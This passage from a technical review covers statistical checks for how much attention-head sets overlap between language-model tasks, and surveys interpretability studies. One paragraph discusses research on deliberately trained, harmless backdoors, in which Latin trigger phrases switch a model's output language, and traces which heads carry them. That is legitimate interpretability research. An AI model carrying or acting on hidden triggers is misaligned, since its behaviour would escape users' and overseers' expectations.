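The numerator counts the ways to pick $m$ heads from task A's set and the other $k-m$ from outside it, and the denominator counts all the ways to pick $k$ heads. If each task's set contains ten of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, the expected number of shared heads is 100/144, or 0.69. The table gives the probability of sharing at least a given number of heads, for the whole model and for a pool of 48 heads.

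| Heads shared, out of ten | Jaccard index | Probability of at least this many, 144 heads | Probability of at least this many, 48 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 52% | 93% |
| 2 | 0.11 | 14% | 68% |
| 3 | 0.18 | 2.3% | 34% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.2% | 11% |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.01% | 2.2% |

### Matching the layers

Important heads may cluster in a few layers, which would raise the overlap expected by chance. Suppose both tasks' sets lie within the same four layers of GPT-2 small, which contain 48 heads. Two random sets of ten from those layers share 100/48, or about 2.1 heads, on average. They share at least three heads about a third of the time, compared with about 2% of the time for sets drawn from all 144 heads.

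Random sets should therefore have the same number of heads in each layer as the real ones. If tasks A and B have $a_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ important heads in layer $\ell$, and each layer has $H$ heads, the expected number of shared heads is

$$E = \sum_\ell \frac{a_\ell b_\ell}{H}.$$

The exact layer counts can raise or lower this number. If both tasks have 1, 2, 3 and 4 heads in the four layers, the expected overlap is 30/12, or 2.5 heads. If task B has 4, 3, 2 and 1 instead, it falls to 20/12, or about 1.7.

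To get probabilities as well as an average, a researcher can generate 10,000 pairs of random head sets with these layer counts and record what fraction overlap at least as much as the real pair. This takes almost no compute because it doesn't involve running the model.

Layer matching also changes what a high overlap means. The real sets may overlap more than unmatched random sets only because both tasks depend on the same layers. If they also overlap more than layer-matched random sets, the tasks share particular heads within those layers. Researchers comparing sycophancy with lying have used both comparisons.

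When sets include MLP blocks as well as heads, the random sets should match the number of each. Two random sets of 24 drawn from Gemma-2-2B's 234 components without this matching would have a Jaccard index of about 0.05. Comparing Li and Subramani's high overlap for addition with that value makes the overlap look far more surprising than it is, because many of the selected components were MLP blocks.

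### Comparing a task with itself

Noise usually makes two sets look more different than they are. Suppose a task depends on ten heads, and a top-ten ranking from a limited sample of prompts includes each one with 80% probability and fills the remaining places with other heads. If the misses are independent, two such rankings share about 10 × 0.8², or 6.4, of the true heads. Their Jaccard index is then about 0.47, even though both come from the same task. If a second task shares five of those ten heads and its ranking is equally noisy, the measured overlap is about 3.2 heads, which gives an index of 0.19 instead of the true 0.33.

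Split-half overlap measures this sampling noise. The researcher randomly divides one task's prompts into two halves, scores the heads on each half, selects a set from each and computes the Jaccard index of the two sets. The researcher repeats this with different random divisions and averages the results. Each half should also supply its own mean activations for the ablation, because shared means would introduce some of the same sampling noise into both sets of scores.

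Each half has only half the prompts, so its scores are noisier than those from the full sample. To make the split-half overlap a fair upper limit, the researcher can compute the cross-task overlap from halves too, using half of task A's prompts and half of task B's. One task may also be noisier than the other. In the simple model above, the limit for the pair is the geometric mean of the two split-half counts. If halves of task A share 8.1 heads and halves of task B share 4.9, two tasks with identical important heads would share about 6.3.

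Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, ran split-half checks on models that grade text, for instance by rating a sentence's grammar from 1 to 5. Their main figures are for edges, the connections between components, ranked by a gradient-based approximation to activation patching. For each model and task, they split the prompt pairs in half ten times and compared the top 100 edges from each half. The average Jaccard index ranged from 0.22 to 0.78, while random sets of edges stayed below 0.07.

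So the upper limit can differ greatly between two tasks in the same study, and it also depends heavily on the number of prompts. When Gemma-3-12B rated restaurant and business reviews, the split-half index was 0.22 with 145 prompt pairs and 0.47 with 500. A cross-task index of 0.20 would be near the limit with the smaller sample but less than half of it with the larger one.

Feldhus and colleagues also compared components, counting heads and MLP blocks together. On the grammar task, the circuits found in Gemma-3-27B from two halves of the data had an overlap index of 0.34 for edges but 0.65 for components. They think the model may have several equivalent routes through the same components, with different routes found from each half. That is plausible, but a model has far fewer components than edges, so random sets of components probably also overlap more than random sets of edges. Working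 out how much more stable the components are would require a separate chance value for each figure.

A bootstrap interval shows the uncertainty in a cross-task Jaccard index. The researcher resamples each task's prompts with replacement, selects new sets of heads and recomputes the index, perhaps 1,000 times. The interval spans the middle 95% of the results. This takes little compute if the replacement averages stay fixed, because the researcher can store and reuse the effect of each ablation on each prompt.

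This interval can be misleading for high overlaps. A resample of 200 prompts contains only about 126 different ones, so it adds noise to an already noisy ranking. If the original sets were identical, resampling could only lower their overlap. The interval also covers only the variation that the resampling includes. If the prompts come from 15 templates, resampling individual prompts mostly tests sensitivity to the names and objects, while resampling whole templates also tests sensitivity to the wording.

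### Reading one value

Suppose two tasks' top-ten head sets in GPT-2 small share four heads, a Jaccard index of 0.25. Both sets lie in the same four layers, and random sets with the same number of heads in each layer share 2.1 on average. When either task's prompts are split in half, the top-ten sets from the two halves share seven heads. The four-head overlap between tasks is also measured using halves of that size.

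Against the whole model, four shared heads look impressive, because random sets would share that many only 0.2% of the time. Within the four layers, they would do so about 11% of the time. The observed overlap is also only part of the way from chance to the noise limit:

$$\frac{4 - 2.1}{7 - 2.1} \approx 0.39 .$$

This suggests that the tasks use the same part of the model. They may also share some of the same heads, but the evidence for that is weak. Their important heads don't seem to be all the same, since repeated measurements of one task agree much better than measurements of different tasks.

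If the rankings were noisier, so that two halves of one task shared only 4.5 heads, the same four shared heads would be about 80% of the way from chance to the noise limit. The data would then be too noisy to distinguish partial overlap from complete overlap. More prompts would help, because they raise the noise limit without changing the overlap expected by chance.

The calculation uses the number of shared heads because the Jaccard index doesn't rise in equal steps with each additional shared head. The result is the overlap's approximate position on a scale from chance (0) to the split-half limit (1), not the percentage of the mechanism that the two tasks share. A result below 0 may mean that the tasks use different heads within the same layers, and a result above 1 usually means that the limit was too low.

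### Testing many pairs

Ten tasks give 45 pairs to compare. If every set contained ten random heads from GPT-2 small, each pair would have about a 2% chance of sharing three or more, so we would expect about one such pair among the 45. A researcher who picked out that pair and reported only the 2% probability would make a chance result look significant.

The simplest correction divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of pairs, 45, giving 0.11%. A pair then needs five shared heads to pass, or seven if all the heads come from the same 48. A less crude method repeatedly generates random sets of heads for all ten tasks at once and records the largest overlap among the 45 pairs each time. It then compares the real overlaps with those maximums. The same approach works when someone has tried several cut-offs and wants to report the one with the most striking result.

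Overlaps between different pairs of tasks also aren't independent evidence. If one head is important for all ten tasks, it adds a shared head to every pair. Even if the other nine heads in each set were random, between four and five pairs would share at least three heads on average, compared with one pair if all ten heads were random. A table full of significant overlaps may therefore come from one or two heads that are important for almost any task.

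Large sets create a different problem because a small excess over chance can be statistically significant. Two random sets of 256 heads from a model with 1,024 share 64 on average. They share 76 or more about 3% of the time, but sharing 76 rather than 64 raises the Jaccard index only from 0.14 to 0.17. A low probability makes luck an unlikely explanation, but it is a poor measure of how similar the sets are.

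### How much the overlap varies within one task

Splitting the prompts at random measures only the noise within one dataset. Researchers usually want to draw conclusions about a broader task, such as adding numbers, and another dataset for that task might give a different circuit.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this on three models and four tasks: identifying indirect objects, adding numbers, completing sequences and remembering which object is in which box. They wrote several variants of each task, for example by replacing names with "Person X" and "Person Y", adding three numbers instead of two, or asking about a different box in the list. For each variant, they ranked edges with a gradient-based method and kept the top 5%.

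The average Jaccard index for each combination of task, model and type of change ranged from 0.30 to 0.66. Random sets of this size have an index of 0.026, as the formula $p/(2-p)$ predicts, so variants of a task overlap much more than they would by chance. But an index of 0.35 between two different tasks would be within the range for variants of a single task, at least for edges ranked this way.

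Rai and colleagues report a Jaccard index of 0.580 between disjoint halves of one variant, which is lower than some of the averages between variants. Different variants are unlikely to be more alike than a variant is to itself, so the halves may have contained too few prompts. One figure also can't be the right upper limit for every task and model.

Rai and colleagues also tested whether a circuit found on one variant works on another by measuring its faithfulness there, with activations from altered prompts as the replacements. A transfer failed if the circuit did worse than the other variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain. They estimated that noise by bootstrapping faithfulness, not overlap. They drew 2,000 pairs of resamples from each variant's 200 test prompts and recorded how far the two faithfulness estimates in each pair differed.

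| Where the circuits work | Pairs of variants | Median Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| Each works on the other variant | 43 | 0.54 |
| Only one works on the other variant | 86 | 0.55 |
| Neither works on the other variant | 7 | 0.45 |

Fewer than a third of the 136 pairs passed in both directions. In all three models, the indirect-object circuits for names and for letters each failed on the other version of the task. The seven pairs that failed in both directions had indices from 0.30 to 0.48, so they still shared many edges.

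The Jaccard index did not reliably predict which transfers would work. Its median was almost the same whether circuits transferred in both directions or only one. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuits for adding two and three numbers had an index of 0.36, yet each did as well on the other variant as that variant's own circuit. On the box task in the same model, the circuits for the first and eighth boxes had a higher index, 0.45, but neither transferred successfully.

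Another of their experiments shows why high split-half overlap isn't evidence of a single mechanism. They mixed addition and box prompts in equal numbers and found one circuit for the mixture in Llama-3.1-8B. This circuit recovered 92% of the logit difference on addition and 70% on boxes. The circuit found on addition alone scored −17% on boxes, and the circuit found on boxes alone scored 12% on addition. Two random halves of the mixed dataset would each contain both kinds of prompt, so their circuits could overlap heavily even though each combined two different mechanisms.

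Small changes in wording can also change the circuits. Feldhus and colleagues reworded the instructions in their rating prompts and found that the circuits changed about as much as they did between halves of the data. Renaming the prompt's labels, such as "Sentence" to "Input", had a larger effect. When Qwen2.5-7B rated how similar two sentences were, the index after renaming was only 0.18 for the top 50 edges and 0.42 for the top 200. They report a range of 0.24 to 0.49 for different rating tasks.

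Circuits from original and reworded prompts can overlap more than circuits from two halves of the same data. For the grammar task in Gemma-3-12B, the Jaccard index for the top 100 edges was 0.56 between original and reworded prompts and 0.35 between halves. This is probably because the original and reworded prompts contained the same sentences and so shared some sampling noise, whereas the halves contained different sentences and fewer of them. The same could happen between tasks if a researcher builds both from one set of sentences. In that case, the split-half check should also use different sentences when comparing across tasks.

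Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for heads rather than edges in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, which studies when models learn to copy a repeated string. For a single prompt, they took saved versions of the model from just before and just after it learned to give the right answer. They inserted each head's later attention pattern into the earlier version and kept the 16 heads that most increased the probability of the right token. This measures which heads helped the model acquire the ability, while mean ablation measures which heads a trained model depends on.

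Across seven training runs of Pythia-410M, a model with 384 heads, the sets of heads for different copying prompts had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, against 0.05 by chance. The index ranged from 0.07, where the sets shared two heads, to 0.45, where they shared ten. Random sets would share at least two heads more than 40% of the time.

The chance values depend on which heads were eligible. Baherwani and colleagues first removed heads that had increasingly attended to the first token, a common pattern that often carries little information. In the run with the most overlap, their chance value of 0.06 implies that about 140 heads remained. If they had used all 384 heads, the chance value would have been 0.02, and the observed overlap would have been about 21 times chance instead of about eight times.

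Each of these rankings comes from a single prompt, so some of the disagreement is probably noise that averaging over many prompts would remove. The model also learned to answer different prompts at different points in training, so the rankings could come from different versions of the model. The low overlap in some runs is therefore weak evidence that the model copies different strings in different ways. None of the three studies measured how well two sets of mean-ablated heads agree for the same task, so anyone comparing such sets across tasks has to measure that agreement on their own model and prompts.

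## How much do important heads overlap between real tasks?

Published Jaccard indices for two tasks' important heads range from 0 to above 0.75, partly because researchers rank heads differently and keep different numbers of them. Merullo and colleagues reported one of the higher figures in 2023 and also worked out what the shared heads do, which makes their figure easier to interpret than most.

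### Indirect objects and coloured objects

Merullo and colleagues compared the indirect-object task with a task about the colours of objects. A typical colour prompt describes a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter on a table, then asks what colour the pencil is. A solved example with other objects comes first, so that the model answers with a colour.

GPT-2 small does the colour task badly, so the comparison uses GPT-2 Medium, which has 384 heads. On 1,000 prompts per task, GPT-2 Medium ranked the right name above the wrong one every time but picked the right colour only 49.6% of the time. It always answered with one of the three colours on the table, so choosing among them at random would give about 33%.

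They ranked heads by path patching rather than mean ablation. For the colour task, they took pairs of prompts that listed the same objects but asked about different ones, and recorded every head's output on both. They then replaced one head's output with its output from the other prompt and let the change reach only a chosen part of the model, while the other heads kept their recorded outputs. The head's score was the resulting fall in the logit difference. Because the other heads' outputs were fixed, backup heads couldn't compensate for the change.

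They worked backwards in three stages. They first let the change reach only the logits, which identified the heads that write the answer. They then looked for heads that influence where those heads attend, and finally for heads that supply information to this second group. The two circuits had the same overall structure.

| Step | Indirect objects | Coloured objects |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a repetition | Induction and duplicate-token heads act at the second mention of a name | Mostly the same heads act at the second mention of an object |
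| Inform the final position | Inhibition heads signal which name to ignore | Content-gatherer heads signal which object the question is about |
| Write the answer | Mover heads copy a name, and a negative mover head lowers the repeated one | Mostly the same mover heads copy a colour |

The shared mover heads contribute most to the model's answer on the colours task. Two of them, heads 15.14 and 16.15, account for 28% and 13% of the logit difference. Both also copy names in the indirect-object task, although another shared head, 18.5, matters more there.

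The main difference is in the middle step. Merullo and colleagues tested the content gatherers' role by stopping them from attending to the words of the question. Accuracy fell to 35%, close to guessing. Doing the same to three random heads from the same layers left it at 49.9%.

To compare the circuits, they kept the top 2% of heads at each stage. The two circuits shared 25 heads. Three inhibition heads and the negative mover appeared only in the indirect-object circuit, and three content gatherers appeared only in the colour circuit. That makes 32 heads in total, so the 78% overlap they report is a Jaccard index of 25/32.

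Two random sets of 29 and 28 heads from GPT-2 Medium would share about two heads, a Jaccard index of 0.04. If both sets were drawn from the same eight of the model's 24 layers, they would still share only about six.

Two choices may have raised the figure somewhat. Merullo and colleagues chose a 2% cut-off because it was the lowest that included the heads they had already placed in either circuit. The stages also depend on one another, since when two tasks share mover heads, the researchers look for influences on the same targets in the second stage. The agreement on induction and duplicate-token heads is therefore more striking, because the researchers traced those back from different heads in the two tasks.

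### Repairing the colour circuit

On the colour task, the inhibition heads suppress right and wrong colours alike. Merullo and colleagues found that these heads spread their attention across all the colour options and the answer to the solved example. Suppressing only the wrong colours should help, because the model's errors all come from choosing the wrong colour from the list. Replacing the heads' outputs with those from another prompt raised the logit difference by 1–3%. The negative mover mostly attends to the first token of the prompt and contributes little.

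Merullo and colleagues then forced all four heads to attend from the final position to the two wrong colours, with half the attention on each.

| Heads redirected | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

Redirecting all four heads corrected 441 of the model's 504 errors and caused no new ones. The researchers had to know the right answer to point the heads at the wrong answers, which makes this result less impressive. The negative mover lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, so pointing it at two wrong colours would help even if the two tasks had little else in common.

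The mover heads provide better evidence because the researchers didn't edit them. When the researchers made the inhibition heads attend to the wrong colours, the mover heads' attention to those colours fell by 8.7% on average, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. The increase was generally largest in the heads that had affected the logits most before the edit (rank correlation 0.69). The connection from inhibition heads to mover heads therefore works on colours much as it does on names, although the model doesn't use it well without the edit.

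Merullo and colleagues suspect the problem occurs because information about which object the question names reaches the inhibition heads too late. The content gatherers are in layers 11 to 13, and the inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13. The overlap calculation counts the inhibition heads as unshared even though they can do the same job on both tasks.

### Control tasks and larger models

To see whether any two tasks would overlap this much, Merullo and colleagues traced two more circuits in GPT-2 Medium. In one task, the model completes a range of years with a later year, and in the other it names a country's capital.

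| Control task | Heads in its circuit | MLP blocks in its circuit | Heads shared with indirect objects | Heads shared with coloured objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later year | 9 | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| Capital city | 7 | 9 | 4 | 4 |

The paper reports these overlaps as 3/18, 4/18 and 4/16 (17%, 22% and 25%). These percentages aren't comparable with the 78% because their denominator is the size of the control circuit alone, and because at least half of the components in each control circuit are MLP blocks, which the main comparison left out.

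Counting only heads and using the sets of 29 and 28 gives Jaccard indices between 0.09 and 0.13. The control circuits have so few heads that the index couldn't have exceeded about 0.3, but the gap from 0.78 is still large.

The controls also show that quite different tasks share more heads than expected by chance. They share three or four, whereas random sets of these sizes would share less than one on average. The shared heads have general roles. The heads shared with the year task are three induction heads, plus a mover head in the case of coloured objects. The four heads shared with the capitals task are all mover heads, which copy the capital's name from information that earlier layers have attached to the country.

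The top-ten comparison in larger models showed five shared heads in GPT-2 Large (a Jaccard index of 0.33) and none in GPT-2 XL. This comparison was less thorough because it covered only the first stage of path patching. Two random sets of ten heads would rarely share even one in either model, so the overlap in GPT-2 Large is well above chance, while the lack of overlap in GPT-2 XL is what random sets would usually give.

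The 0.78 figure covers all three stages, while 0.33 and 0 cover only one, so together they don't establish a steady decline with model size. All five shared heads in GPT-2 Large are mover heads. In GPT-2 XL, five of the top ten heads for the indirect-object task had the same function on both tasks (four movers and a negative mover), but none of them ranked in the top ten for the colours task.

### The same operation on different content

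In *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, Lan, Torr and Barez (2023) chose tasks they expected to be alike: continuing sequences of numerals, number words and months. In one prompt, three people are born in February, March and April, and the model has to supply the next month.

Their method is close to the standard one. In GPT-2 small, they replaced the output of one head or MLP block at a time with its mean on corrupted prompts, where a random sequence such as "8 1 4" replaced "1 2 3". If the model kept at least 80% of its original logit difference, they removed the component permanently. Because each test ran on a model without any components removed earlier, the order of removal could affect which heads remained. They then removed individual heads from the resulting circuits and measured the drop in performance.

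| Head removed | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −44% | −79% | −52% |
| 4.4 | −33% | −34% | −73% |
| 7.11 | −42% | −45% | −45% |
| 9.1 | −35% | −28% | −43% |
| 1.5 | −28% | −19% | – |

Removing any of the first four heads reduced performance on every task by more than 20%. Three of them seem to form a chain. Head 4.4 links neighbouring members of a sequence. When Lan and colleagues gave the model numerals in shuffled order and months in the correct order, the head linked the months but not the numerals. Head 7.11 carries this information to the last token, and head 9.1 attends to the latest member of the sequence and helps predict the next one.

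The tasks don't depend on these heads equally, though. Number words rely most on head 0.1, and months rely most on head 4.4. We also can't calculate overlap from this list, because Lan and colleagues defined important heads as those that matter for all three tasks. A full comparison would have to include heads that matter for only one task.

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) report a Jaccard index for two closely related behaviours in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*. They studied backdoors, which are behaviours trained into a model that appear only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. The developers of the GAPERON models deliberately included two harmless ones. One sequence of three Latin words makes the model switch from English to French, and another makes it switch to German.

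For each trigger, Lasnier and colleagues averaged each head's output over prompts containing the real trigger. They then inserted this average into a prompt with made-up Latin words in place of the trigger and measured how much more likely the French or German continuation became. This method differs from mean ablation because it uses the mean to restore a signal rather than remove one.

The two triggers shared three of their top ten heads in the model with 1 billion parameters (a Jaccard index of 0.18), five in the 8-billion model (0.33) and six in the 24-billion model (0.43). The rise may partly reflect cleaner measurements, since the results for the French trigger were noisy in the smallest model.

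The trigger heads also overlapped with the heads that matter when the preceding text really is in French or German, with Jaccard indices from 0.18 to 0.43. Lasnier and colleagues calculate a chance value below 0.01 for all these comparisons. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the trigger heads are mostly in the upper third of the layers. Drawing random heads only from that third would triple the expected number of shared heads, but that number would still be less than one.

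A head shared by both languages could still write something different for each. Lasnier and colleagues examined the most strongly shared head in each model and found that its French and German outputs pointed in largely unrelated directions. Within each language, its average output for the trigger was usually similar to its output for text in that language.

Ablating the heads shared between the triggers and ordinary language made German continuations harder to predict in all three models, but had almost no effect on French in the two larger ones. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that these two models saw so much French in training that they have other ways to produce it.

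### Tasks from different domains

*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) tests whether language models have a separate network for grammar and word use, as some neuroscientists believe the human brain does. The paper uses five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters to compare five formal tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject, with five functional ones, such as recalling a capital or tracking which box an object is in.

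Their circuits consist of connections between components, including MLP blocks, rather than heads. They ranked the connections with a gradient-based approximation to activation patching and kept the fewest that preserved 85% of the model's performance. On average, circuits for subject–verb agreement contained 0.71% of the connections, and those for coloured objects contained 3.00%. Two random circuits, each with 3% of the connections, would have a Jaccard index of about 0.015.

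| Pairs of tasks | Jaccard index |
|---|---|
| All pairs, median | 0.11 |
| Two formal tasks, median | 0.15 |
| Two functional tasks, median | 0.11 |
| One of each, median | 0.11 |
| Indirect objects, coloured objects and box tracking, average | 0.27 |
| Country to capital and capital to country | 0.43 |

Most pairs of circuits overlap more than expected by chance, but circuits for formal tasks overlap only slightly more with each other than with those for functional tasks. Differences in circuit size limit some of the Jaccard values. If one circuit has 0.71% of the connections and the other has 3.00%, their Jaccard index can't exceed 0.24, even if the larger circuit contains the smaller.

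The indirect-object and coloured-object tasks are again in one of the most similar groups, this time in five newer models and with a different method. The overlap is much lower than 0.78, but comparing connections is stricter than comparing heads, because two circuits can use the same heads and connect them differently.

The overlap could have come from MLP blocks, since every block appeared in every circuit. When Hanna and colleagues removed the connections common to all the tasks, the circuits shrank by at least half, but the median index fell only from 0.11 to 0.10. They also repeated the comparison with whole heads and MLP blocks, and the same groups of tasks stood out. Those circuits contained about a quarter of the components on average. Random sets of that size have an index of 0.14, so a low index between them may be no higher than chance.

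Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty (2025), in *K-MSHC*, compared only attention heads. They tested Gemma-9B on judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a sum is correct, and whether a short word problem has the right answer. Their search removes groups of heads and looks for a small set from which any ten can restore at least a quarter of the lost performance. They measured performance by how well a simple classifier can separate correct from incorrect examples using the model's final-layer vectors, which doesn't show whether the model itself would answer correctly.

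The comparison used the heads that the search selected most often over 20 runs. At the loosest of three cut-offs, the Jaccard index between grammar and arithmetic was about 0.20. At the middle cut-off, it was about 0.09 between grammar and arithmetic, and 0.10 between arithmetic and word problems. At the strictest, the tasks shared very few heads.

The difference between 0.09 and 0.10 is too small to support Chowdhary and colleagues' conclusion that grammar and arithmetic share weaker heads, while arithmetic and word problems share stronger ones. The fall in overlap at stricter cut-offs isn't good evidence of specialised heads either, because smaller random sets also overlap less. Chowdhary and colleagues don't give the set sizes, so readers can't calculate the overlap expected by chance. The search also found somewhat different heads from run to run, which would lower the overlap between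 any two tasks.

Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, report both a chance value and a comparison within one domain. They studied passages that models had memorised from training data, where the model could reproduce 32 tokens exactly after reading the previous 32. To test a head, they replaced its output with the average output of the other heads in its layer and measured how much of the memorised passage changed. This average varies with the prompt, so the method differs from mean ablation.

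Their printed formula counts the tokens that stay the same, but the text says higher scores mean greater importance. The results make sense only if the scores count changed tokens, which is probably what they intended.

Across 18 models, the average Jaccard index between the top 20% of heads for different domains, such as code and legal text, ranged from 0.14 to 0.52, with a median of 0.19. Randomly chosen sets of heads of the same size would average 0.11. Pairs of examples from the same domain had average indices between 0.58 and 0.97, which can stand in for a split-half limit. If we convert the indices to numbers of shared heads, we can place each model approximately on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (this limit).

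| Model | Between domains | Within a domain | Position between chance and limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2 1B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| OLMo3 32B | 0.22 | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| StarCoder 7B | 0.14 | 0.97 | 0.05 |

In OLMo2 1B, passages from different domains depend on nearly the same heads as passages from one domain. In StarCoder 7B, which was trained only on code, different domains share barely more heads than random sets would. Few heads are important in every domain. About 1.4% of the heads in OLMo3 32B were in the top 20% for every domain, and none of the heads in Pythia 12B were.

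Tasks can depend on the same heads even when their overlap isn't very high. In the four video models of *Beyond Head Importance*, the Jaccard index between actions and objects was only 0.22 to 0.42, but ablating the top quarter of heads for actions also substantially reduced accuracy on the other tasks. Ablating about half the heads in one of the four, V-JEPA, made little difference to any task when the least important heads were ablated first.

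### Two parts of one task

Overlap can also be low within what looks like a single task. In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) divided translation into choosing the right language and preserving the meaning of the sentence. They gave models five example translations, corrupted in one of two ways. They either translated the examples into a mixture of languages, which removed the information about which language to use, or replaced the translations with unrelated sentences in the right language, which removed the link in meaning.

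Each head was scored by inserting its average output from the uncorrupted prompts. In Gemma-3-12B, the top 5% of heads for language and for meaning had a Jaccard index of 0.13, compared with 0.03 by chance, so each set shared about a quarter of its heads with the other. Only five to ten heads, less than 1% of the total, stood out clearly, so most of the heads in these sets had fairly small effects. The index mainly reflects overlap among these weaker heads and is a poorer guide to whether the strongest ones are the same.

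The most important heads for each part looked largely the same across 20 translation directions. Changing the languages therefore seems to have affected the ranking less than switching from the language part to the meaning part.

### Comparing the results

| Study and model | Tasks compared | Ranking and cut-off | Single-head mean ablation? | Jaccard index | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merullo and colleagues, GPT-2 Medium | Indirect objects, coloured objects | Path patching, top 2% of heads at each stage | No | 0.78 | 0.04 |
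| Merullo and colleagues, GPT-2 Large and XL | Indirect objects, coloured objects | Path patching to the logits, top 10 heads | No | 0.33 and 0 | Below 0.01 |
| Lan and colleagues, GPT-2 small | Numerals, number words, months | Repeated pruning, 80% performance threshold | Partly: means, but with other components already removed | Not calculable from the shared heads alone | – |
| Lasnier and colleagues on triggers, GAPERON 1B, 8B and 24B | French trigger, German trigger | Restoring a head's mean output, top 10 heads | No | 0.18, 0.33 and 0.43 | Below 0.01 |
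| Hanna and colleagues, five models | Formal and functional language tasks | Approximate patching of connections, 85% of performance | No | Median 0.11 | About 0.015 for two 3% circuits |
| Chowdhary and colleagues, Gemma-9B | Grammar, arithmetic, word problems | Removing groups of heads, three cut-offs | No | About 0.20 to near 0 | Set sizes not given |
| Chen and colleagues on memorisation, 18 models | Memorised text from different domains | Replacement with the average of other heads, top 20% | No | 0.14 to 0.52 | 0.11 |
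| Lasnier and colleagues on translation, Gemma-3-12B | Choosing the language, preserving the meaning | Restoring a head's mean output, top 5% | No | 0.13 | 0.03 |

None of these studies mean-ablates one head at a time in an otherwise intact model and then compares tasks by Jaccard index. Sheng and Fu used mean ablation to compare models rather than tasks, while Li and Subramani compared tasks using approximate scores and included MLP blocks.

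Mean ablation also doesn't suit every task. Park and colleagues consider it good for finding a small circuit on tightly controlled prompts, but they used zero ablation for long mathematical solutions. The figures in the table are therefore only a rough guide to what the standard procedure might find, and can't serve as a benchmark for it.

The values in different rows aren't comparable either. The overlap between the indirect-object and coloured-objects tasks was 0.78, 0.33 or 0, depending on the GPT-2 model and the number of stages, and the group of tasks containing both averaged 0.27 in the study of connections. A new result of 0.3 could be high or low, depending on which of these values it is compared with.

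Model size has no consistent effect either. As size increased, overlap fell in the GPT-2 models and rose for the language triggers. However, both comparisons in the larger GPT-2 models and all the trigger comparisons used the top ten heads. For memorised text, overlap fell sharply from the smallest Pythia and OLMo2 models to the next size up, then changed much less. It stayed nearly flat in two other model families.

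Comparisons within a study are more useful because the method stays the same. They suggest that overlap depends more on the operation the model performs than on the subject matter. The circuits for the names and colours tasks overlap more than most, and both tasks require the model to find an item in the prompt and copy it, though names and colours have little in common. Arithmetic and choosing a later year both involve numbers, but Hanna and colleagues found no especially high overlap between them in Llama-3 8B. The two parts of translation use mostly different heads, even though they belong to the same task.

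The evidence for this pattern is limited because tasks that require similar operations often have similar prompts too. The two capital-city tasks in Hanna and colleagues' study share both structure and subject. In the same study, a task about word categories, such as completing "Roses are a type of" with "flower", grouped with the tasks that involve copying from the prompt, even though its answer doesn't appear in the prompt. Its circuit was one of the larger ones, so size may explain part of that result.

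## Does high overlap show that two tasks share a mechanism?

The argument from a high Jaccard index to a shared mechanism has a step that researchers often leave unstated. In full, it goes:

1. The same heads matter for both tasks.
2. A head does the same job wherever it matters.
3. Therefore the two tasks share a mechanism.

A high Jaccard index is evidence only that two tasks use many of the same heads. A head can do unrelated jobs on different inputs, so the shared heads may not do the same job on both tasks. Even if they do, the tasks don't necessarily share a mechanism. The shared job may be one that every task needs, or it may only be the last step of producing an answer in a certain format. The heads may also pass their results to different parts of the model on each task.

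### Parts that every task needs

Li and Subramani object that earlier comparisons treated shared components as evidence of a shared algorithm without ruling out that every task needs those components. This is a reasonable worry about any study that reports only an overlap, but it is a little unfair to Merullo and colleagues, who also traced two control tasks and showed that redirecting a few heads repaired performance on the colour task.

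Li and Subramani's six tasks were adding two-digit numbers, evaluating true-or-false expressions, identifying indirect objects, answering multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage, answering easy multiple-choice science questions, and answering hard ones. They used five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families.

Both of Li and Subramani's attribution methods multiply the change in a component's output between an original and a corrupted prompt by an estimate of how strongly that output affects the right answer. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages this estimate over five points between the two prompts. Relevance patching (RelP) gets it from a single backward pass with modified rules. They applied each method to heads and MLP blocks, and then separately to the individual neurons inside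 those blocks.

Under EAP-IG, the component circuits of two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, while the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task averaged only 0.23. Changing the method therefore changed the circuit more than changing the task did. This suggests that overlap does not directly measure shared mechanism, and that some of the 0.56 reflects the kind of component EAP-IG tends to select on any task.

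To find out whether the circuits were specific to their tasks, Li and Subramani ablated each one and measured the damage to all six tasks. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the fall in accuracy on task A when they ablate task B's circuit, the specificity gap for task A is

$$G_A = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A}\Delta_A^B .$$

If ablating addition's own circuit lowered accuracy on addition by 70 points, and ablating the other five circuits lowered it by 66 points on average, the gap would be 4 points. The table gives the averages over models and tasks. Its third column shows how much more accuracy is lost by ablating each circuit than by ablating a random set of heads of the same size, as a share of the original accuracy.

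| Units in the circuit | Attribution method | Damage beyond a random set | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 56% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 11% | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 49% | 29.4 points |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 50% | 26.8 points |

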